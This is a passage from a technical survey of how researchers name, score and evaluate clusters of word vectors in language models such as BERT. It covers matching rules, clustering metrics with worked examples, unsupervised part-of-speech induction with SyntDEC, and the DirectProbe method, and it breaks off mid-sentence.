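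## Naming clusters and scoring them against linguistic categories

A clustering algorithm returns numbered groups of words and no account of what the members share. Researchers can read the members and give each group a name, or they can compare the members with gold labels, the categories that human annotators have assigned, such as parts of speech. Reading can turn up categories that no tagset contains, but it is slow and depends on the reader. Matching is fast and repeatable, but it finds only categories that someone has already defined.

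Dalvi and colleagues named clusters and scored them against linguistic categories in their 2022 study of BERT, and many later studies follow their procedure. They took each layer's vectors for about 210,000 words in news text and used Ward clustering to divide them into 1,000 clusters.

### Reading BERT's clusters

Annotators evaluated 279 clusters, a random sample of the 1,000 in the final layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, next to the sentences the words came from. They first decided whether the cluster was meaningful, which could mean that its words were alike in meaning, grammar or spelling. If so, they named it, reusing an existing label where one fitted. The names run from general to specific, as in "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and one cluster could have several. Annotators then saw the cluster beside its sibling in the merge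 tree and judged whether the two made sense as one group.

After three annotators had answered and a further step had settled their disagreements, 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1 percent) counted as meaningful. So did 142 of 187 sibling pairs, which suggests that the tree captures real levels of generality. (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptX*, mention six linguists rather than three annotators. Perhaps three of the six judged each cluster.)

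Fleiss' kappa for the first question was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' raw agreement was 91.7 percent, but nearly all the answers were "yes", and two people who each said "yes" to a random 87 percent of clusters would agree about 78 percent of the time. The kappa probably overstates agreement between annotators, because it compares each annotator with the final consolidated answer, which that annotator had helped to produce. The annotators did not judge any random groups of words, so we don't know how often they would have found a meaning in those.

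The annotation produced 174 labels, of which 152 concern meaning, 11 spelling, 10 word form and one sentence structure. These counts do not establish that meaning organises BERT's final layer almost entirely, because two choices in the method favour semantic labels. Annotators were instructed to look for semantics first and syntax second, and the word filter had already removed prepositions and other closed-class words.

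Individual clusters are more informative than these totals. Two sibling clusters of decimal numbers look almost identical as word lists, but one holds percentages, such as the number in "9.6%", and the other holds sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". The Penn Treebank tags both the same way, and the difference isn't visible from the numbers alone, so BERT must have used the surrounding words. Other clusters separate land animals from sea animals, or collect references to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

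Some clusters reflect social associations in the training text. One grouped "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", including uses where the sentence didn't indicate anyone's gender. Another grouped "Musa", from a list of booked footballers, with Arab names. Dalvi and colleagues warn that a loan prediction system should not rely on such information. The clusters show that the vectors contain these associations, but not that a system built on BERT would act on them.

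### A dataset made from the clusters

Dalvi and colleagues then extended their labels to 997,195 words from two million news sentences and called the result BERT ConceptNet. They trained a logistic regression classifier to assign new vectors to the annotated clusters. Assigning each vector to the cluster with the nearest centre had worked less well, which they attributed to the clusters' irregular shapes. The classifier had 75 percent precision on held-out data. To raise the precision, they kept only assignments to which it gave a probability of at least 0.97.

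The dataset records how BERT groups words, so its labels are a poor gold standard for testing BERT itself. In a small case study, Dalvi and colleagues needed 19 of BERT's neurons to identify Muslim names, a label from the new dataset, and 74 to identify the category "person" in an existing corpus. They conclude that the narrower concept has more specialised neurons. But the name labels came from a classifier that used BERT's own vectors, so BERT's neurons would be expected to predict them easily.

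### Matching clusters to existing categories

For the automatic comparison, Dalvi and colleagues applied the matching rule that Hawasly and colleagues later used, with a threshold of 90 percent instead of 95. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* gives the rule in its clearest form. A cluster $C$ matches a category $G$ if

$$\frac{|C \cap G|}{|C|} \geq 0.9.$$

The news text had no annotations, so the researchers used taggers built on BERT to add part-of-speech and other grammatical labels. They also looked up each word in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and in LIWC, a list of psychological word categories.

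In the final layer, 30 percent of the clusters matched a part of speech, 23 percent matched a pattern of capitalisation, and 10 percent matched a semantic tag. Every other set of categories matched fewer than 9 percent. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share matching a part of speech rose to 50 percent, so about a fifth of the clusters mix fine tags within one broad category. One of these clusters contains several forms of the same kind of verb.

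The 30 percent is consistent with the 87 percent that people found meaningful. A reader can immediately recognise a cluster of foods and plants, but it fails the 90 percent rule if it mixes singular and plural nouns, which have different tags. Clusters also combine words from across the broad categories, such as "Sweden" and "Swedish".

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports much higher figures, with 83 to 87 percent of last-layer clusters in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R corresponding to a single part of speech. The vectors probably came from models fine-tuned for each task, because the study explains predictions on particular tasks and its sentiment clusters split into positive and negative. If so, the figures can't be used to judge models that haven't been fine-tuned.

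The rule also doesn't account for categories that no cluster matches. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* therefore adds a second measure, coverage, the share of categories that at least one cluster matches. In the last layer of CodeBERT, a model of program code, 328 of 350 clusters matched a syntactic tag, but together they covered only half of the tags. The 328 matches are also less impressive than they seem, because a code token's spelling often determines its syntactic role.

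### What changes from layer to layer

Annotating every layer by hand would have taken too much work, so Dalvi and colleagues used the automatic matches to compare layers. Clusters of words that share letter sequences are most numerous at the static embeddings and decline steadily from there, probably because words that share a word piece start out with similar vectors. Clusters based on suffixes peak in the lower-middle layers, perhaps because a suffix such as "-ful", unlike an arbitrary string such as "ome", carries grammatical information. Parts of speech, semantic tags and phrase types are most visible in the middle and upper layers.

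By contrast, clusters match WordNet and LIWC categories best at the static embeddings, and the match declines after the middle layers. This is partly because both resources give a word the same category in every sentence, which suits static embeddings because they also stay the same in every sentence.

Clusters of sentence-initial words appear mainly in the last layers. Dalvi and colleagues found this unexpected because BERT adds a signal for word position at the input. The signal is evidently too weak in the lowest layers to dominate the distances between word vectors. The published curves show each category relative to its own peak, so readers can see where a category is most visible but can't compare how common different categories are in a given layer.

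### ConceptX and the comparison of models

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, turned the matching into a general framework called ConceptX and applied it to seven 12-layer models. They kept words that occurred at least ten times, took up to ten occurrences of each and again made 1,000 clusters per layer. (Anyone reimplementing ConceptX should note that the printed formula divides by the size of the category rather than the size of the cluster. The examples make clear that the authors meant the cluster.)

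The table gives averages over all layers. "Any category" includes spelling, capitalisation, grammar, WordNet and LIWC.

| Model | Any category (%) | Part of speech, fine tags (%) | Part of speech, coarse tags (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, cased | 47.2 | 13 | 42 |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4 | 16 | 43 |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0 | 26 | 53 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 72.4 | 24 | 47 |
| RoBERTa | 50.1 | 18 | 43 |
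| ALBERT | 51.6 | 17 | 42 |
| XLNet | 43.6 | 17 | 39 |

Cased BERT's score of 13 percent here is lower than its 30 percent in the earlier study because this average includes the lower layers and the word sample is different. In every model, coarse tags matched at least about twice as many clusters as fine tags.

Sajjad and colleagues suggest that the multilingual models match more categories because learning many languages is harder and forces a model to learn more about language. Their breakdown suggests that much of the gap comes from vocabulary instead. A vocabulary shared by many languages consists largely of short pieces, and up to 48 percent of clusters matched only a shared letter sequence. But the multilingual models also lead on parts of speech, so the difficulty of learning many languages may still explain part of the gap.

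A higher match doesn't indicate a better model. XLNet has the lowest match in the table but outperforms BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The match also depends on the list of categories, since a cluster that doesn't match one set can match another. In cased BERT, allowing each cluster a combination of up to three fine part-of-speech tags raises the share explained from 13 to 38 percent. The broad pattern across layers held when Sajjad and colleagues used 600 clusters or a different sample of words.

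### Scores for a whole clustering

The 90 percent rule gives a cluster of five words as much weight as a cluster of five thousand, and it treats 89 percent purity as failure. Researchers who want to compare entire clusterings use scores that count every word. Take twelve words in three clusters:

| Cluster | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
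| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Many-to-one accuracy is the fraction of words whose gold label matches the most common gold label in their cluster. Here A is labelled "noun", B "verb" and C "adjective", so the accuracy is (5 + 3 + 2)/12, or 0.83. The measure is called many-to-one because several clusters may take the same label.

V-measure uses entropy, the uncertainty about a random word's label, measured in bits:

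$$H(G) = -\sum_g p(g) \log_2 p(g).$$

With six nouns, four verbs and two adjectives, $H(G)$ is 1.459 bits. Once you know which cluster a word is in, 0.595 bits of uncertainty remain on average, written $H(G \mid C)$. Homogeneity is the share of the uncertainty that the clusters remove. Completeness asks the reverse question, how well the label predicts the cluster, and V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two:

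$$h = 1 - \frac{H(G \mid C)}{H(G)}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid G)}{H(C)}, \qquad V = \frac{2hc}{h + c}.$$

In this example the table is symmetrical, so homogeneity and completeness are both 0.59, and so is V-measure.

B-cubed computes precision and recall for each word, then averages them. A word's precision is the share of its cluster that has the same label, and its recall is the share of all words with that label that are in its cluster. Both counts include the word itself. Each noun in cluster A has a precision and recall of 5/6, while the stray noun in cluster B has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1/6. Over all twelve words, average precision and average recall are both 0.74, so their harmonic mean, the usual B-cubed score, is also 0.74.

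Adjusted mutual information corrects for luck. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that the clusters reveal about the labels, here 1.459 − 0.595 = 0.864. Shuffling the labels at random among the words would still leave some accidental overlap, which averages 0.323 bits for groups of these sizes. The score subtracts this expected value from both the result and the maximum:

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(H(G) + H(C)\bigr) - E[I]} = \frac{0.864 - 0.323}{1.459 - 0.323} = 0.48.$$

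A clustering no better than chance scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

### Comparing results with different numbers of clusters

The scores behave very differently when the same twelve words fall into more clusters or fewer.

| Clustering | Clusters passing the 90% rule | Many-to-one | V-measure | B-cubed | Adjusted mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All words in one cluster | 0 of 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
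| A, B and C | 1 of 3 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Six pairs, each with one label | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Twelve single words | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

In the last row, every word is in its own cluster, so the clustering shows no structure. It still gets perfect many-to-one accuracy, and every cluster passes the 90 percent rule. Splitting a cluster can never lower many-to-one accuracy, so a study with 1,000 clusters has a built-in advantage over one with 50.

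V-measure penalises the single-word clusters for their low completeness (0.41), but their perfect homogeneity still brings their score to 0.58, almost the same as that of the three sensible clusters. The problem remains in larger data. With 200,000 words and a label entropy of 4 bits, single-word clusters would have a V-measure of about 0.37. Random clusters with hundreds of words each would score close to 0, so the inflation mainly affects clusterings with many tiny groups.

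Only adjusted mutual information gives 0 to both useless clusterings in the table. It is the safest single score for comparing different values of K, but which clustering is better also depends on whether the researcher wants pure groups or whole categories. Adjusted mutual information is higher for the six pure pairs than for A, B and C, while B-cubed is lower for the pairs because it penalises splitting a category more heavily. Reporting homogeneity and completeness separately shows how pure the groups are and how well each category is kept together.

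Cluster size has the same effect on the 90 percent rule. If 30 percent of the words are nouns, a random pair consists of two nouns 9 percent of the time, but a random group of ten reaches 90 percent nouns only about once in 7,000 tries. Sajjad and colleagues recognized this problem when they chose K, the number of clusters. A cluster containing only "good" and "great" would match "adjective", and a high K would produce many such matches. The silhouette method suggested the opposite extreme, just ten clusters. They tried values from 200 to 1,600 and chose 1,000, but the match rate at that K still has no chance level to compare it with.

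### Names from language models

People can read a few hundred clusters, but a full analysis of one model produces many thousands. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) used ChatGPT instead of people to name the BERT clusters. Human judges found 90.7 percent of the names acceptable. ChatGPT made errors on clusters whose words shared a grammatical property rather than a meaning.

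The study of code models found a similar weakness. With carefully designed prompts, 95.8 percent of GPT-4o's labels were acceptable. Its semantic tags were better than the human ones for 83.2 percent of clusters, but its syntactic labels were better for only 38.4 percent. A single expert made these judgments, and undergraduates supplied the human labels. When the prompt contained only the tokens, without their context, GPT-4o labelled "<" an opening bracket in a cluster where the symbol marked a type constraint.

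A judge would find it hard to reject "words related to sport" as a name for a cluster of ice hockey terms, even though it is imprecise. Feldhus and Kopf's (2025) survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, reports that machine-written descriptions are often too broad and that they change with the prompt and the model that writes them.

A stricter test uses the name to make predictions. In the best-known version, which OpenAI applied to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a second model reads a neuron's description and predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each word. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more. For clusters, one could give the second model a name and a mix of new members and words from neighbouring clusters, and ask it to pick out the members. Feldhus and Kopf caution that a good result may reflect the second model's skill at spotting patterns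 as much as the quality of the description.

Recent studies give the names a more limited role. In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), a Mistral model labelled each cluster in two to six words, using the cluster's most frequent tokens, four sample contexts and the words the analysed model most often predicted next. The study treats these labels as "hypotheses for inspection" and does not use them to score the clusters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) used an automated system to annotate a training corpus with over 33,000 concepts, and included a human study to check that the concepts were meaningful to people and not merely fluent.

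In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) used two fixed labels instead of free-form names. They divided the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions and had GPT-5-mini label each region in a sample as broad, covering a theme such as films, or narrow, built around a word such as "in". They checked its answers against those of graduate students. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number grew, while Llama's stayed mostly broad even at 32,000. Fixed labels lose detail, but they let researchers compare models without interpreting thousands of differently worded names.

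The clustering method can also affect how consistently people interpret the results. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, 14 people tried to infer how a model had classified film reviews by looking at concepts extracted from it. Their agreement was moderate for ordinary clusters (kappa of 0.59) and much higher for concepts from the study's own method, a form of vector quantization (kappa of 0.864).

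### Clusters without a name

Dalvi and colleagues called a cluster uninterpretable if people could find no relation among its words, and suggested that BERT may have learned some relations that humans cannot grasp. This is possible, but the 36 uninterpretable clusters in their sample are weak evidence for it. Ward clustering assigns every vector to a cluster, so some clusters may consist of vectors that fit nowhere else, and others may combine two good categories because K was too low.

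In other cases the annotators may not have known enough. One named cluster contains *Game of Thrones* characters, which would look like a random list to someone who had never heard of the series. The annotation platform that Alam and colleagues describe includes a web search for this reason. Mousi and colleagues found that ChatGPT could name 21 of 26 clusters that people had marked as uninterpretable, so wider knowledge probably helps.

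But both language models and people may find a theme in almost anything. Shafran and colleagues offered "no pattern" as an answer, and both the students and GPT-5-mini rarely chose it. Nearly all the regions may have had a pattern, or the question may have encouraged everyone to see one. These explanations are hard to tell apart without random groups for comparison, so a cluster that has been given a name may still not reflect a real pattern.

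Between 28 and 56 percent of the clusters in the ConceptX models matched no linguistic category on the list, but Sajjad and colleagues could easily describe many of them. For example, one contained verbs with related meanings in the past tense, the present tense and the "-ing" form, a coherent category that the tagset does not include.

When nobody can describe a cluster, a sensible first step is to repeat the clustering on another sample of text. If the same words don't group together again, the cluster was probably an accident. If they do, they may share a property that a word list can't show, such as frequency or position in the sentence. For example, the words in BERT's sentence-initial clusters can look unrelated in a word cloud, and the pattern becomes obvious only when the annotator reads the sentences.

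## Recovering parts of speech and phrase types without labels

Part-of-speech induction sorts the words of a text into grammatical categories without labelled examples. It is a harder test of clustering than matching, where a study with 1,000 clusters can set aside those that match nothing, and small clusters are almost automatically pure. In induction, every word counts towards the score, and the number of clusters normally equals the number of tags, which is 45 for the Penn Treebank. If a model's vectors differ mainly by topic, the clusters will group words by topic and score poorly.

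Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2022) used this task to study BERT in *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax*. They found that k-means does not work well on the raw vectors, which they attributed to the high number of dimensions. Their system, SyntDEC, therefore learns a lower-dimensional space and the clusters in it at the same time.

### How SyntDEC works

SyntDEC starts from one vector of 768 numbers per word, the average over all of BERT's layers. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, turns each vector $x$ into a code $z$ of 75 numbers and $z$ back into an approximation $x'$. Training reduces the reconstruction error:

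$$L_{rec} = \sum_x \lVert x - x' \rVert^2.$$

K-means on the codes then supplies the starting centres $\mu_j$, one per tag. From here on each word belongs partly to every cluster. Its degree of membership comes from Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which falls off slowly with distance:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert z_i - \mu_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k} (1 + \lVert z_i - \mu_{k} \rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

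Suppose there are two clusters, and a word's squared distances to their centres are 1 and 4. The weights are 1/2 and 1/5, so the memberships are 0.71 and 0.29.

No labels are available to correct these memberships, so SyntDEC builds a target out of the memberships themselves. It squares them, divides by the total membership $n_j$ of each cluster, and rescales them to sum to 1:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij}^2 / n_j}{\sum_{k} q_{ik}^2 / n_{k}}, \qquad n_j = \sum_i q_{ij}.$$

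Squaring strengthens the word's assignment to the nearer cluster. With two clusters of equal size, the word above has a target of 0.86 for the nearer one. Dividing by $n_j$ lowers the targets for large clusters. If the nearer cluster were ten times as large as the other, the word's target for it would drop to 0.38, and training would push the word away from that cluster.

The clustering loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the memberships are from the target:

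$$L_{KL} = \sum_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

Reducing the loss moves the cluster centres and changes the encoder, so the codes shift towards the centres. SyntDEC then recomputes the target and repeats the process.

On its own this loss has a useless solution. Suppose the encoder sends every word to the same point. All words then have the same memberships $q_j$, each $n_j$ equals the number of words times $q_j$, and the target works out to exactly $q_j$. The divergence is zero, the lowest possible value, although the codes no longer distinguish any words. Gupta and colleagues did find that training with the divergence alone easily put everything in one cluster. They prevent this by keeping the reconstruction error in the total,

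$$L = L_{KL} + \lambda L_{rec}, \qquad \lambda = 5,$$

since no decoder can rebuild different vectors from a single point.

### Results on the Penn Treebank

The corpus is about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. BERT here means multilingual BERT, a version trained on many languages.

| Method | Many-to-one accuracy (%) | V-measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown clustering | 65.6 | – |
| K-means on BERT vectors | 72.4 | – |
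| Autoencoder, then clustering | 75.3 | 0.699 |
| SyntDEC | 77.6 | 0.725 |
| SyntDEC with spelling features | 79.5 | 0.739 |
| Best specialised system (He and colleagues, 2018) | 80.8 | 0.741 |

The spelling features are vectors for the last three letters of each word. They add only about two points, whereas Gupta and colleagues report that two specialised systems lose nearly 14 points without such features. BERT's vectors therefore seem to already contain much of the information in word endings. For comparison, supervised taggers exceed 97 percent on this corpus.

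The ranking in the table is uncertain. *Bridging Pre-trained Language Models and Hand-crafted Features for Unsupervised POS Tagging* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists Brown clustering at 76.1 on the same corpus, a figure from a different, earlier evaluation. If that figure is the fair one, k-means on BERT does worse than a 1992 method that only counts adjacent words. The top of the table is also uncertain. When Zhou, Zhang and Bansal (2022), in *Masked Part-Of-Speech Model*, reran the system of He and colleagues and chose among runs without using the labels, it scored 75.6 instead of 80.8.

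Zhou, Li and colleagues also raised the record to 83.2. Their system predicts tags from the vectors of ELMo, the older language model, and then tries to rebuild each word from its tag using hand-written features such as suffixes, hyphens and capital letters. Removing these features lowered the score on their development data by 6.5 points, while replacing ELMo with a network trained from scratch lowered it by 4.8. A high induction score can therefore depend more on spelling features than on the language model, so the version without those features is more informative about the model.

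Even with a score of 83.2 percent, the clusters still differ considerably from the tagset. Zhou, Li and colleagues' score drops to 65.8 percent if each tag can be assigned to only one cluster.

SyntDEC improves on k-means mainly for nouns, numerals and pronouns, but it still confuses the fine-grained verb tags. Zhou, Zhang and Bansal found the same weakness in their induction model. The tag for present-tense verbs like "walk" in "they walk" occurs 15,377 times in the corpus, yet it was not the most common tag in any of their clusters. The model grouped most of these verbs with infinitives or with forms like "walks".

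Their clusters were also too even in size. In the Penn Treebank, 29 percent of the tags cover fewer than 3,000 words each, but only one induced cluster was that small. SyntDEC's target distribution penalises large clusters, which may well make its cluster sizes too even as well.

### Other languages and phrase types

Gupta and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 75.7 percent on a ten-language collection with 12 broad tags, compared with 71.4 percent for the best earlier system. The gain is almost zero in French and nearly seven points in Japanese.

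They then learned clusters from English alone and applied them to the other languages without further training. The mean score over the other nine languages was 73.6, compared with 75.6 for clusters learned in each language. The published mean of 73.9 includes English. French and Italian did better with the English clusters than with their own, while German lost almost ten points. Multilingual BERT evidently places nouns of different languages in similar regions, at least relative to verbs. The test measures only whether the groupings transfer, because many-to-one scoring names the clusters using the gold labels of the test data.

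Multilingual BERT also beat English BERT on English, by about five points in Gupta and colleagues' comparison. They offer no firm explanation, but when single layers are scored, the multilingual model already leads by 66.9 to 60.5 at layer 0, before any attention step has brought in context. This suggests that its vocabulary is a more likely cause than better representations of English sentences.

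To recover phrase types, the system has to group a phrase such as "in the garden" with other prepositional phrases. SyntDEC represents a phrase by joining the vectors of its first and last words. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 64.0. DIORA, a network built for unsupervised parsing, scored 62.5, and its more elaborate variants scored up to 66.4.

Most of this success depends on how SyntDEC represents the phrase. When Gupta and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words instead of joining those of the first and last, SyntDEC scored 40.8, barely above k-means at 39.9. With the joined vectors, even the autoencoder without the clustering loss reached 61.2. Gupta and colleagues suggest that averaging destroys information about word order. Another explanation is that the first word often identifies the phrase type, since a phrase that begins with "in" is nearly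 always prepositional. In that case, the clusters may reflect the part of speech of one word more than the structure of the phrase.

### How free of supervision is it?

Gupta and colleagues call SyntDEC a "supervision-free" probe, and no label enters its training loss. But annotations still shape the experiment at several points.

The number of clusters equals the number of gold tags. For phrases, the boundaries come from hand-annotated trees, so the method only has to label each phrase. Gupta and colleagues also chose their settings on the English 45-tag task, where training and evaluation use the same text. They searched over ways of combining layers and word pieces and over the length of the spelling features.

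How much this help matters varies. The settings chosen on English also worked in nine other languages, so they probably don't just happen to suit one tagset. Gupta and colleagues report the final training step of every run in their main results, and using labels to choose the best step would have raised SyntDEC's accuracy only from 77.6 to 77.8. The risk is larger for some earlier systems, which Zhou, Li and colleagues warn were probably tuned on their evaluation scores because training loss is only loosely related to accuracy. They recommend separate training, development and test sections, and their own system scored 82.9 on the test section.

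Using gold phrase boundaries is the biggest concession to labeled data. *On Eliciting Syntax from Language Models via Hashing* (2024) does without them by inducing a grammar that finds both the phrases and their categories. The number of clusters is easier to handle because researchers can vary it. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), which clusters texts by emotion rather than grammar, tries every number from 2 to 35 and checks whether the groups stay stable when k-means starts from different points.

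### The disagreement over layers

Supervised probes and SyntDEC give different answers about which layers hold syntax. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick gave a probe more and more layers, from the bottom up, and recorded how much each new layer improved its score. If $\Delta^{(l)}$ is the improvement from layer $l$, the expected layer is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{l} l\, \Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l} \Delta^{(l)}}.$$

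Gupta and colleagues rebuilt this probe, then repeated the procedure with SyntDEC instead of the probe. SyntDEC's expected layer was higher than the probe's for both part-of-speech tags and phrases in both versions of BERT, and they conclude that unsupervised induction benefits more from higher layers.

Based on the published scores, SyntDEC's expected layer for parts of speech is about 5.4 in multilingual BERT and 4.0 in English BERT. These estimates are sensitive to small changes in the scores. In multilingual BERT, all twelve layers together raise accuracy by only 8.2 points, so moving the final score up or down by 1.4 points, its standard deviation across runs, would shift the expected layer to 6.3 or 4.0, respectively.

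A high expected layer also doesn't mean that the top layers cluster best. The table shows SyntDEC's accuracy on single layers, with gold labels used to choose the best training step for each layer.

| Model | Layer 0 (%) | Best layer (%) | Layer 12 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.9 | 79.2 (layer 5) | 71.9 |
| English BERT | 60.5 | 73.9 (layer 6) | 67.2 |

The supervised probe, by contrast, stayed competitive in the upper layers.

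The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the probe's are F1 and SyntDEC's are many-to-one accuracy. More importantly, the probe has less room to improve. A supervised tagger can get most words right from their identity alone, so it is close to its best score after a layer or two and later gains are tiny. The expected-layer formula divides by the total gain, so it treats a one-point rise and a ten-point rise alike.

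The scores also differ because clustering can miss a category that a probe finds easily. Such a category may account for very little of the variation in the vectors, as Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Everyone Was Right*. They took 78 English word forms that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and analysed their vectors in six models that generate text. They standardised the dimensions so that a few dominant ones could not distort the result, then divided up the variation. Word identity accounted for 19 to 38 percent of it, the particular context for 56 to 72 percent, and the general difference between nouns and verbs for only 1 to 3 percent.

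A difference of that size would hardly affect k-means clusters, but a probe can detect it. Even after Houghton and colleagues removed the general noun–verb direction from the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, a probe separated the noun uses of a word from its verb uses with 94 percent accuracy, where chance is 50. Words with two roles are the hardest case for clustering, and unambiguous nouns and verbs may lie further apart. Still, the result helps explain how syntax can remain decodable in BERT's upper layers after the clusters have faded.

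### Adding transitions between groups

SyntDEC clusters each word separately, although grammar also governs which categories follow which. Fu and Lapata (2022), in *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations*, model both. They place 2,000 learned vectors, called states, in the space of BERT's last layer and assign one state to every word. If $r_t$ is the vector of word $t$ and $s_{z_t}$ the vector of its state, a sequence of states has the probability

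$$q(z \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{t} \exp\left(r_t^{\top} s_{z_t}\right) \exp\left(s_{z_{t-1}}^{\top} s_{z_t}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities of all sequences sum to 1. The first factor rewards a state that fits the word, and the other rewards neighbouring states that fit each other. A small recurrent network learns to rebuild the sentence from its states, which forces the states to be informative. Fu and Lapata discard this network after training.

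The transitions in the decoded text look like grammatical constructions. One pair of states covers "to buy", "to sell" and "to build". Another covers passives such as "caused by" and "made by". States for words like "to" link many other states, and sentences with similar structure pass through some of the same sequences of states. The product of two state vectors is the same in either order, so the formula can't explain the word order in these examples, which must come from BERT's vectors and from the network that rebuilds the sentence.

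Fu and Lapata used the 90 percent rule to match the states with automatic part-of-speech tags. In the last layer, 804 states matched, compared with 392 when the state vectors were fixed at random, but the matching states covered 53 percent of the words in both cases. States learned from BERT's static embeddings covered 65 percent. By coverage, the last layer's learned states recovered parts of speech no better than random ones, so the number of matching states is a doubtful measure of success. Fu and Lapata also used labels in choosing the model, by keeping the run with the most matches.

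### Models that generate text

Newer models have been studied with other methods, which give no accuracy figure to compare with SyntDEC's. The closest to label-free induction is *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024), which applied independent component analysis to Llama 3 70B. This technique finds directions that vary as independently of one another as possible. The 512 components included some for nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, pronouns and prepositions, and others for topics such as musical instruments and pharmaceutics.

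*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) looks for parts of speech in a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each of the model's vectors from a few active features out of a large learned set. No feature corresponded to a whole tag. It took 498 features to cover the 17 tags, and 12 percent of those features served more than one tag. Nouns and verbs needed larger groups of features than determiners. The study used gold tags to select the features, so it shows how the categories are spread across features but not that they can be found without labels.

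In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied how syntax is encoded across the layers of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They used other language models to generate about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of part-of-speech tags but unrelated meanings. They then tested whether sentences that are close neighbours have partners that are also close neighbours, using a similarity score where 0 means no relation. When they joined the vectors of the last six tokens in order, similarity stayed above 0.7 in every layer, so syntax in this model is not confined to one band of layers. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones. Joining the tokens in order raises similarity between sentences with the same tags because it lines up nouns with nouns. When Acevedo and colleagues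 averaged the tokens instead, this similarity was lower, though still above 0.4 in every layer.

A model may also parse sentences well without grouping its word vectors by category. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) describes a small network that learned to parse without labels or trees. For 16 of its 19 words, the nearest word vector belonged to a word of the same category. A second network, trained to imitate the first, produced valid parses for 98.9 percent of new sentences, but the same was true of only 7 of its 19 words. Clustering the second network's word vectors would therefore have underestimated its grammatical ability.

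## Combining clustering with labels

Clustering without labels can miss a category that occupies only a few dimensions of the vectors, and a supervised probe can fit labels that have little to do with how the vectors are arranged. Several methods between these two use labels in a restricted way. DirectProbe uses every word's label, but only to decide which groups may merge. Latent subclass learning uses a single yes-or-no label, and any finer categories have to emerge during training. In recent work on speech models, researchers use labels to choose dimensions and then measure clusters in them.

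### Version spaces

A probe's score depends on the classifier as well as the vectors. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, trained the same small network ten times to label the meanings of prepositions, and its accuracy varied by up to 8 points. They therefore set out to describe every classifier that fits the labelled data, instead of judging the vectors by one of them. This set is called the version space. For a representation $E$, labelled data $D$ and a family of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$, it is

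$$V_\epsilon(\mathcal{H}, E, D) = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H} \mid \mathrm{err}(h, E, D) \le \epsilon \,\},$$

where err is the error on the training data and $\epsilon$ is the error one is willing to tolerate.

Nobody can list all these classifiers, but each must draw its boundaries through the gaps between words with different labels, and wider gaps leave room for more boundaries. DirectProbe approximates the version space by mapping these gaps. It divides the words into as few groups as possible, such that all the words in a group share a label and the convex hulls of groups with different labels don't overlap. In two dimensions, a convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

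### How DirectProbe merges groups

Every word starts as its own group. The algorithm tentatively merges the two groups with the same label whose averages are closest. If the merged group's hull overlaps a group with another label, the algorithm rejects the merge and doesn't try that pair again. It stops when no permitted merge is left.

Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with nouns at 1, 2 and 7 and verbs at 4 and 5. The algorithm merges the nouns at 1 and 2, and it merges the two verbs. Merging {1, 2} with 7 would give a hull from 1 to 7, which contains both verbs, so the algorithm rejects that merge and ends with three groups for two labels.

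In hundreds of dimensions, no one can compute a hull directly. But two hulls are disjoint exactly when a hyperplane separates them, so DirectProbe looks for a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that

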